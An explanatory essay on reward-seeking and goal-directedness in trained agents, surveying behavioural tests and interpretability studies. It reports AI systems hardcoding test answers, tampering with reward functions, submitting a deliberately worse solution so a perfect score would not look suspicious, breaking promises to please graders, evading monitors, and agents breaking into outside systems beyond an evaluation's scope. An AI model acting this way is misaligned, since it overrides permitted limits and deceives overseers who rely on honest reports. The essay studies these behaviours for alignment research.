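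AlphaZero combines a value function with search. Its network picks out promising moves and estimates who will win from each position. The program uses both to search many moves ahead, then plays the move that the search ranks highest. After each game, training adjusts the network to agree better with the search's choices and with the actual result. Because the search favours positions with high estimates, it is subject to the optimizer's curse. In chess, training partly corrects these errors, because the program plays into positions that it has overrated, loses and lowers its estimates. An agent in the wider world may not get the chance to correct a badly wrong estimate after acting on it.

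Turner didn't expect search guided by a learned value function to make an agent want reward, though he suspected that this depends on how much of the agent's thinking is search. He made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that by definition chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. If designers build a planner that predicts its future rewards and searches for the most rewarding plan, it seeks reward regardless of what it learns in training, because they programmed it to.

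Turner and a commenter disagreed about a case in between. An agent has learned to like raspberries, which bring a reward of 1, and comes to a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. Turner argued that an agent that understood its own training would stay out of the maze, because getting the blueberry would teach it to want blueberries and it would then get fewer raspberries. The commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre. He argued that an agent that can predict a large update can also predict a large reward, and he was confident that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, would take the blueberry. A third participant pointed out that an agent may predict a reward without being moved by it, if its choices depend on a learned value function that favours only raspberries.

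The commenter replied that efficient planners use their predictions to update their value functions, so the function that steers the agent would soon reflect the blueberry's value. That is plausible for a program designed this way, but it doesn't have to be true of an agent that keeps its knowledge about rewards separate from what it values, like a person who knows that a drug would feel wonderful but doesn't want it.

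Steven Byrnes proposes that the human brain keeps them separate in roughly this way. One part of the brain learns to predict the world, another learns which thoughts and plans are promising, and a third, largely fixed by genes, issues rewards for things like food and friendship. An AI with the same design would come to like ideas that were active when rewards arrived. After a few early successes, Byrnes thinks, it might like the idea of completing the task, of getting reward, or both, and he finds it hard to predict which. He would therefore weaken Turner's claim that an agent "won't" try to maximise reward to "won't necessarily". Like Turner, he thinks it matters what the agent never tries. An agent that explored everything would eventually drop an anvil on its own head, so designers will build more careful agents. A careful agent that likes completing tasks may never find out how much it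 would like the reward button.

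## What behaviour can show

If training can produce either kind of agent, designers have to find out which one they have. Turner's planner was easy to classify because anyone can read its code, but people have to judge a trained network largely by what it does. The basic test is to build a case where achieving the goal and getting the highest evaluation require different actions, and see which action the agent takes.

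### Testing the diamond maker

Suppose the company gives its system the choice that separated the two copies in the workshop, between an ordinary run of the press and the odd text that scores a million but leaves the tray empty. If the system picks the odd text, the company might conclude that it wants high scores.

That conclusion depends on three assumptions. The system has to know that the tray will be empty, because if it trusts the checker more than its own forecast, it may be expecting a million diamonds. It also has to be able to carry out both plans, since a system that can't work the press hasn't turned down the chance to use it. And the company shouldn't train the system on the results between trials, or later trials will measure what the system learned from earlier ones.

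An honest choice is harder to interpret, because a system that wants high scores may suspect a test and choose the ordinary plan to avoid being retrained. Suppose a diamond-seeker picks the ordinary plan 95% of the time, allowing for mistakes, and a wary score-seeker picks it 60% of the time. Choosing the ordinary plan then multiplies the odds that the system wants diamonds by only 95/60, or about 1.6, while an empty tray multiplies the odds that it wants scores by 40/5, or 8. Repeating the test helps if the score-seeker is only sometimes suspicious. If it recognises the test every time, the company learns almost nothing from seeing it choose the ordinary plan, however often the test is repeated.

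### The coin at the end of the level

Foster's example of the coin that someone moves comes from a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun from pixels. The generated levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

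Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In a failure of skill, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it wasn't completely indifferent to the coin.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper by Rohin Shah and others, reports a similar result. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to follow it anywhere. These results are encouraging for designers who can list the situations in which pursuing a substitute would differ from pursuing their goal, because they can include those situations in training.

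The original agent might have wanted to reach the end wall rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and carried on through it every time, which favours the explanation that it wanted to go right.

The experiment with the wall also tested the critic, the part of the training system that predicts reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions right next to the wall, with no discernible difference when the coin was there. So the agent kept moving away from the positions the critic rated highest. Kenton and colleagues had modelled such an agent as having the critic's output as its utility, which would make it a grader-optimizer. That description is wrong for this agent, even though the critic helped train it.

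Other tests in the same study separated different pairs of goals. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in mazes was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had left open whether the colour or the shape mattered. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to collect the key icons from the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

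All of these tests set one feature of the game against another, but none separates the coin from the reward, because touching the coin and receiving the reward were the same event in every level. An agent that follows the coin everywhere might want the coin or, in principle, the reward that comes with it. Asking which it wants makes sense for a language model that has read about reward, but hardly for a network that sees only pixels and has no evident way to represent its reward.

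CoinRun also can't show how the agent chooses. Langosco and colleagues point out that other objectives might explain the behaviour, and say they haven't shown that the agent searches for ways to reach a goal. It may instead have learned thousands of reactions that usually move it to the right. As with the student who ends every essay with a quotation, we can predict much of what the agent will do without assuming that it wants anything.

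### Why more observation isn't enough

One might hope to settle such questions by watching an agent in enough situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this can't work without assumptions about how the agent plans. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which states what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any such function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy π, and needs to find p and R such that

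p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because we can always define a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. Suppose we know what the system in the workshop would do in every situation, and it always makes as many diamonds as it can. It may want diamonds and plan well, it may hate diamonds and always choose the actions that serve its goals worst, or it may want nothing and simply have a habit of making diamonds.

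This resembles the earlier construction, in which every policy maximises some made-up utility function, but it goes further because here every goal fits every policy.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. One can build the degenerate explanations from the policy with a few extra lines of program, so they are about as simple as any explanation of that policy can be. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases will usually be more complicated. Reversing both the wishes and the planner also adds almost nothing to the complexity, so "hates diamonds and plans perversely" is nearly as simple as "likes diamonds and plans well". (These results depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann state them only semi-formally for that reason.)

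In practice, people assume that others mostly do what they think will get them what they want, so nobody concludes that a chef who cooks well every night hates food. Given such assumptions, a separation test can be very informative. The theorem shows that these assumptions don't come from the behaviour, so a tester needs another reason to make them.

The most important assumption in the workshop is about what the system believes. A system that picks the empty tray may want a high score and know that the tray will be empty, or it may want diamonds and wrongly believe that the checker is right. We can distinguish these two cases if we can change only the system's beliefs and check that the change has worked. Foster's criterion avoids the theorem in another way, because it concerns what an agent's decisions depend on, given how the agent works internally, but this means that behaviour is only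 evidence of what they depend on.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Researchers have also tried to measure how goal-directed an agent is, instead of asking whether it has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. The paper's measure compares two predictions of an agent's choices, one assuming that the agent pursues a given goal with some level of competence and the other assuming that it chooses at random.

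For a single choice among n options, the measure is

max over β of E[log π_β(d) − log(1/n)].

Here d is the option the agent takes, and π_β(d) is the probability that a goal-seeker of competence β would take it. At β = 0 the goal-seeker chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on a goal also gives that side 80%, and its average log probability is −0.50. A coin toss gets −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because the measure captures only how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

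We can apply this to the two diamond makers. Each day the system chooses between running the press and feeding the checker some odd text. On half the days the text would get the higher score, and on the other days the press would. Only the press ever makes diamonds, and both systems know all this. Count a day as a success for the diamond-seeker if there are diamonds on the tray, and for the score-seeker if it gets the higher of the two scores. If each system takes its preferred option 90% of the time, the results are:

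| | Measured toward diamonds | Measured toward the score |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond-seeker | 0.37 | 0 |
| Score-seeker | 0 | 0.37 |

If the text never worked, all four numbers would be 0.37. The measure therefore needs a separation test as much as an ordinary observer does. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices can affect a later result only through an intermediate one, the agent will appear at least as directed toward the intermediate result as toward the later one. So if the system can influence its score only by changing what is on the tray, even a pure score-seeker will appear at least as interested in the tray as in the score. The theorem no longer applies once the system can change the score in some other way.

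The result also depends on what we choose to measure. If nobody thinks to measure the checker's score, the score-seeker in the table looks like a system with no goal. Any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum with respect to its own actions, so measuring how directed a language model is toward the text it writes would tell us little. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different results if their first steps differ and lead them into different situations.

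Low output can result from a lack of ability as well as a lack of motivation. A system strongly motivated to make diamonds will still make few if it is bad at working the press. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by estimating a model's abilities from smaller subtasks, then measuring how fully the model uses them on a larger task. Most of the models tested didn't use their abilities fully. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes similar precautions by testing ability separately and making controlled changes to the environment. It also examines the network's internal activity.

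Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these methods can measure goals objectively. One of their arguments is that the same goal can be described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could also ask whether it would still run if it couldn't eat the cheese until tomorrow. One can always add another condition like this, and observers will disagree about which conditions matter. They conclude that a measurement shows only how well some formal model fits a system.

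No experiment will reveal the one correct description of what an agent wants, but a designer rarely needs it. The company wants to know whether its system will leave the tray empty when that would raise its score. The company can test this without deciding whether the system wants diamonds, good diamonds or diamonds by Friday. Such fine distinctions are a more serious problem for Shah's worry about quartz, because there the designer may not know which ones to test.

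### Cheating on the test and wanting the reward

These questions matter in practice because language models often cheat. A model asked to write a program may hardcode the answers to the tests, so that the program passes without doing its job. People commonly call this reward hacking, and many took it as evidence against Turner's claim that training does not make systems want reward. In 2025 he replied that the term covers both specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers, and reward optimization, in which the system tries to raise the reward for its own sake. He had written only about reward optimization.

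Specification gaming is common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests in eight environments. Every frontier model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of these environments. The kind of reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length raised the average rate of gaming in all but one. But a model that hardcodes answers might want the tests to pass, or want reward. It might think its user only cares about the tests, or it might be following a habit from training without wanting anything in particular.

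Turner's criterion for a reward optimizer is a separation test. The agent must reliably prefer reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. Hardcoding answers doesn't satisfy this criterion, because it produces both the reward and the passed tests.

His 70% threshold applies to a system produced by standard training that also tries to influence the reward signal. He predicted that nobody will find such a system. Even if someone does, he doesn't expect researchers to show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible. They could show this, for example, by reproducing the result in a model that had never read about AI, or in one that had but no longer held the stereotype of the misbehaving AI.

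The first prediction is harder to disprove than the criterion suggests, because a counterexample must involve a system influencing the reward signal. For Turner, reward optimization includes choosing actions because they bring reward, even without any tampering. A system could therefore count as a reward optimizer by always preferring reward to finishing its task, yet never touch the machinery that issues its rewards. His prediction would still hold even though his claim about what training produces would be wrong.

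Carson Denison and colleagues tested for tampering directly in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained Claude, Anthropic's language model, in steps meant to lead it toward changing its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000. Turner reads this as support for his view, since a system that wanted reward above all should have tampered much more often. That inference is reasonable for tampering, but the experiment used a model from 2024 and doesn't show how often a model picks an ordinary action for the sake of the reward.

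It would be convenient if we could learn this from what models write. Reasoning models produce a long text before they answer, and some of them mention reward in it. Turner lists four ways to read a sentence like "to get higher reward, I should do X":

- The model uses "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.
- It has read many texts in which AIs think about reward, and is continuing the pattern.
- It wants reward as a means to something else.
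- It wants reward for its own sake.

In 2022, he had argued against only the last of these. Training also affects what a model writes in ways that have little to do with its motives. In the study of specification gaming, it was hard to tell whether reinforcement learning makes models think more about such matters or just write down more of what they were already thinking.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show how much stated reasons can vary when the behaviour is the same. They trained several copies of a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded these copies and the original model for answering harmful requests phrased as maths problems. By the end, all of them answered such requests at about the same rate. In 92% of their harmful answers, the copies trained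 on the rules argued that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. The additional arguments came from the earlier training.

One of the rules prohibited gaming an evaluation, so the researchers trained the models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. They then evaluated the models on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the copies learned to cheat too. The copies still cheated less on written tasks that looked nothing like the programming ones. Automated monitors also caught a smaller share of the copies' cheating than of the original model's. So a rule that a model can recite may have little influence where training has rewarded breaking it.

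### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test for reward-seeking without relying on a model's account of itself by changing its beliefs about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this test and comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is any process that judges the model, such as a reward model in training or a monitor after release.

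The simplest version would be to tell the model in its instructions what the grader likes, but capable models often treat this as a test. One concluded that it should side with the user because the graders would reward that, which is how the wary score-seeker behaves. The researchers therefore gave the model the belief through further training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the belief was true. The documents described what people and graders prefer but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model couldn't just copy the behaviour.

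In the early attempts, researchers took models trained to please one party, such as OpenAI's leadership, and taught them what someone else preferred. The attempts failed because the models took these preferences as evidence of what the first party wanted. A model trained to please the leadership read that European law favoured a certain way of writing code, decided that the leadership must want to comply, and changed its code. Likewise, a model that wants to help its users might learn that the grader likes something and infer that users like it too.

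The solution was to teach the model about two parties who want opposite things. In one copy of the model, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In another copy, their preferences are the other way round. Let R be the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks. The measure is

R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double).

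The difference is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the users. For most comparisons, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds because a rate near 0 or 100% can't move much further. Quotation marks are a good choice because the program works equally well with either kind, so there is no other reason to choose one over the other.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tried to identify which was which. The method worked in most cases, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader.

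They then examined four intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed only to improve ability and included no safety training. Across 14 kinds of programming task, the later versions followed the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed little from version to version. If the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, we would expect those results to change too.

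The most worrying result involved a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. In one condition the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other they said the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
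|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking its promise at about the higher rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty led it to keep its promise most of the time, even though the documents also said that the leadership would rather it finished the task. After reading the documents, the early version broke its promise less often in both conditions, probably because all the documents discussed honesty at length. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

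Training that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to rewrite the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that the average shift in coding style toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the other, Kimi K2.5. Since the documents never mentioned rewriting tests, the training had apparently taught the models to try to satisfy graders more generally, as well as to rewrite tests.

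Two earlier experiments offer similar evidence. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used similar documents to teach a model about the biases of reward models. They trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that this training hadn't covered. A general aim of pleasing reward models explains this more easily than a separate habit for each bias, though the researchers had set out to produce such an aim. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat in the kind of programming tasks the company uses to train its products. These models also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Changing the instructions to allow the cheating partly prevented this wider misbehaviour, which fits Mallen and Shlegeris's point about permitting what training rewards.

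### How close this comes to a grader-optimizer

Højmark and colleagues' results are the best behavioural evidence so far that ordinary training can make a language model care about its grader's judgement. They don't show that any model wants approval for its own sake, because a model that wanted something else and expected to lose influence if it scored badly would behave the same way. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, the test can't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer. It does make the loosest of Turner's four readings less likely for these models, because a model that says "reward" but only means "doing well" shouldn't change its behaviour when the grader's preferences change.

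The tests also differ from Turner's criterion because neither offers reward without task completion. Either kind of quotation mark completes the task, and the model that breaks its promise does so to finish its work. Some of the researchers' other examples come closer. In one, a user asked for an odd number, a note in the file revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 gave an even number. However, the researchers chose such examples for their clarity. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the early and late versions of o3 acted for the grader's benefit in 39 to 42% of cases. That is well below Turner's 70%, though it doesn't directly measure what he predicted, and these actions needn't involve influencing the reward signal.

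The method is also open to doubt. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before it worked, so if another model showed no effect, they couldn't tell whether it was indifferent to graders or hadn't absorbed the belief. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and all the evidence about how reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. A more capable model might also notice that someone had altered its beliefs, and then this test would have the same weakness as telling the model what the grader wants.

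A model can think about its grader without aiming for the highest score. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model got hold of the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It wrote that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that cared only about its score on that task would have had no reason to give any of it up, unless it expected to lose even more if it was caught.

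The most serious incident so far is also hard to interpret. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Khursheed and colleagues note that the agents had acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the permitted scope, so they don't appear to have simply misunderstood the rules.

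METR's finding shows what the agents were looking for, but not why. They may have wanted a high score, either for its own sake or to protect some other aim. Or they may have wanted to complete the task and treated the scorer as the best available evidence of what it required. Or perhaps examining the scorer had often helped in training and had become a habit. To test for habit, one would have to give such agents clear instructions and convince them that knowing about the scorer couldn't raise their score. An agent acting from habit would probably still look, but one that wanted a high score or was only trying to understand its task would have no reason to. Telling those two apart would take another test, in which the agents know exactly how the scorer works and can see that it rewards something other than what they were asked to do.

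## What the inside of a trained network can show

When an agent's behaviour fits several motives, researchers can look at what its network computes while it chooses. To turn each input into an action, the network calculates thousands or millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. If the agent's choice depends on either the diamonds or the score it expects, some activations should encode that expectation.

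### What each account predicts

Suppose the diamond maker is choosing between two plans, and researchers can find the activations that encode how many diamonds it expects from each. If the agent steers toward diamonds, raising that number for one plan should make the agent more likely to choose it. Raising the score it expects from the checker should make no difference if the expected number of diamonds stays the same. A grader-optimizer should show the reverse pattern, choosing by expected score even when its network represents the tray as empty.

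Finding a score inside the network isn't enough to tell the two kinds of agent apart, since Turner's diamond-seeking planner also compares plans by a number. So we need to distinguish the diamonds the agent expects, the verdict it expects from the grader, and its own preference between the plans. Editing the preference should change the choice in both kinds of agent, but the preference depends on the expected diamonds in the diamond-seeking agent and on the expected verdict in the one that maximises an evaluation.

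A network might also represent none of these. An agent that has learned to run the press whenever the light is green could make many diamonds without any activation that encodes a prediction of them.

### Reading activations and changing them

Probing is a way of reading a variable from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the variable's value, record the activations, and fit a simple formula that predicts the value from the activations. The formula, called a probe, is often a weighted sum. If it also predicts the value on new inputs, the activations contain information about the variable.

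The network may still not use the information a probe finds. A network that sees the whole workshop probably carries some trace of the press's colour, which a probe could detect even though the colour doesn't affect what the agent does. Diamonds and scores are even harder to separate because they nearly always rise together, so a probe that predicts the checker's score may be detecting the expected number of diamonds instead.

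To find out what the network uses, researchers have to intervene by changing some activations and watching what the agent does. They can set activations to zero, replace them with activations from a run on a different input (activation patching), or add a fixed pattern of numbers, called a vector, to push the network in some direction (steering, in a narrower sense than Turner's). If the choice changes as predicted, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, then the choice depends on the information those activations carry. This applies Foster's notion of a decision factor inside the network. A probe can't establish this dependence because it only shows correlation.

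Probes and interventions give different results in practice. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a small OpenAI model moves through a grid toward a goal. Probes could read the positions of the agent and the goal from its activations, but simple patching didn't reliably change where it went. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a model that receives conflicting instructions, such as to answer both in plain text and in a structured data format. The direction in its activations that best separated the cases wasn't the best for changing its answers.

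Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough edit breaks the network. With one setting in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, 98.3% of the edited model's answers were repetition loops, so asking which instruction they followed was meaningless.

### Cheese in a maze

The clearest evidence for the steering account comes from a small network that navigates mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on 100,000 generated mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

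In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the causes of this behaviour. They began with about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork at some square. Always guessing that the agent will reach the cheese is correct 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, is correct 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps between them. So the agent seems to be drawn to cheese that is close in a straight line, even if the path there is long.

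About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers inspected them and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the agent mainly, though not solely, through the cheese's location.

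The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent would take each step along the direct path to a target square. Averaged over all the squares of small mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures overstate the effect of the edits, because the agent would walk toward some of those squares anyway on its way to the corner. Squares far from that route were hard to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

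They also calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects.

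This is close to what Turner's account predicts. The agent's choices depend on where it represents the cheese, and its two aims are active to different degrees in different mazes. However, the edits in effect give the agent false information about where the cheese is. They show that the agent responds to the cheese's location, which we also learn by moving the cheese. Like the CoinRun tests, the experiment couldn't separate the goal from the reward that came with it.

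### Looking ahead in chess

The maze agent may just react to what it sees at each step. To learn how a network compares plans, researchers need one that plans, and chess is a natural place to look for one. The program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a separate search, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which processes a position once and picks a move. Without search, the network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

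The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network works this out in advance, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the first move. The researchers tested this on 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the stronger network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. Then they copied activations from the run on the changed board into the run on the original, one square at a time.

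Copying the activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most sensitive of the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the square of the first move.

The researchers also found part of the route this information takes. Networks of this type contain attention heads, which in this case copy information between squares. One of the 360 heads often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking only that connection, one of about 1.5 million such connections, lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

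A probe on the trained network identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy. The untrained copy serves as a control, because a sufficiently powerful probe could solve the puzzle by itself.

So the network looks ahead, at least in difficult positions, but this doesn't tell us how it chooses among lines of play. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line and didn't test whether the network compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network considers several sequences of moves and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network also estimates who will win, using the same activations from which it picks a move. None of these studies showed that it picks a move by comparing such estimates.

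Even a network that looks ahead may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles that the network gets wrong, and argues that learned habits can override its look-ahead. If so, showing that a network can forecast an outcome doesn't show that the forecast determines what it does.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have learned more about planning from Sokoban than from chess, by studying a type of network that performs several rounds of computation before each move. The network is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and has no built-in planner or world model.

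Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the routes improved during the wait.

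To check that the agent follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited its activations to represent that it would never use the short route and would set off along the long one. When the routes were for the agent itself, it took the long one in 90 to 99% of trials, depending on which layer of the network they edited, compared with about 30% when they used vectors from untrained probes. When the routes were for a box, the edits succeeded in 56 to 81% of trials, compared with 4 to 32% for the untrained probes.

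The evidence that the network also evaluates its plans is weaker. In some levels, the decoded plan starts with an obvious route that is blocked, then changes to one that works. Bush and colleagues present these as examples and don't measure how often the network evaluates a plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. They found that particular channels hold the plan directly, without any need for a probe. A high value in a "box moves right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The plan develops roughly as follows:

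1. The network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these pieces square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Where a path runs into a wall, the network produces negative values. These spread back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
4. If a box still has two possible directions, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

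When the researchers erased the information that 59 of these path channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, while erasing 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers could also change the agent's next move by editing the channels for box movements, which worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% using the earlier probes. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using the probes only 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also picked up channels that were correlated with the plan but did not drive it.

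This network builds several parts of a plan at once and chooses between rival routes by comparing numbers. Taufeeque and colleagues think these numbers resemble a value function, but they don't match the reward. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1, so longer routes should have lower values, but in these channels they don't. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Its preference for short routes therefore comes from how it finds plans, not from lower scores for long ones.

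Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. That seems a fair description, since the network searches for routes that get boxes onto targets. It is less clear that the numbers in its channels amount to an objective. The network chooses between routes based on these numbers, but we have no sign that it plans to make them high. Turner said he had no objection to this kind of planner.

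### Goals and preferences in language models

The game-playing networks can't be used to test evaluation-seeking because they have no representation of a grader. Language models were trained on text about graders, and several studies from 2026 look for goals or evaluations in the models' activations.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, asked a model with 32 billion parameters to write programs that carry out several tasks in order, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting something. They found 122 attention heads that together carry the next task. If they copied the output of these heads into a separate run of the model and asked what operation was being performed, the model could usually describe it. This worked about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% a little later, still three words or symbols before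 the new task began. (Another language model judged the descriptions, and it gave credit for partly correct ones.)

The researchers also copied the heads' output from a Python program into a C++ one. The model then wrote code for the same task in C++ in up to 96% of cases. So the heads represent what to do separately from the words used to do it. Editing this representation of a target redirects the model's behaviour, as the steering account predicts. However, the target is a step the user has just asked for, and the experiment doesn't show why the model follows the request. A model that did so only to please a grader would also need to keep track of the next step.

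The best evidence for an evaluation that controls choices comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had a model choose between pairs of tasks and used its choices to calculate a score for how much it favoured each task. Then they trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's activations. They call the probe's weights a preference vector. On topics the probe hadn't trained on, its predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.83 in Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.87 in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Probes that used another model's summary of the text did worse, so the preference vector doesn't just identify what a task is about.

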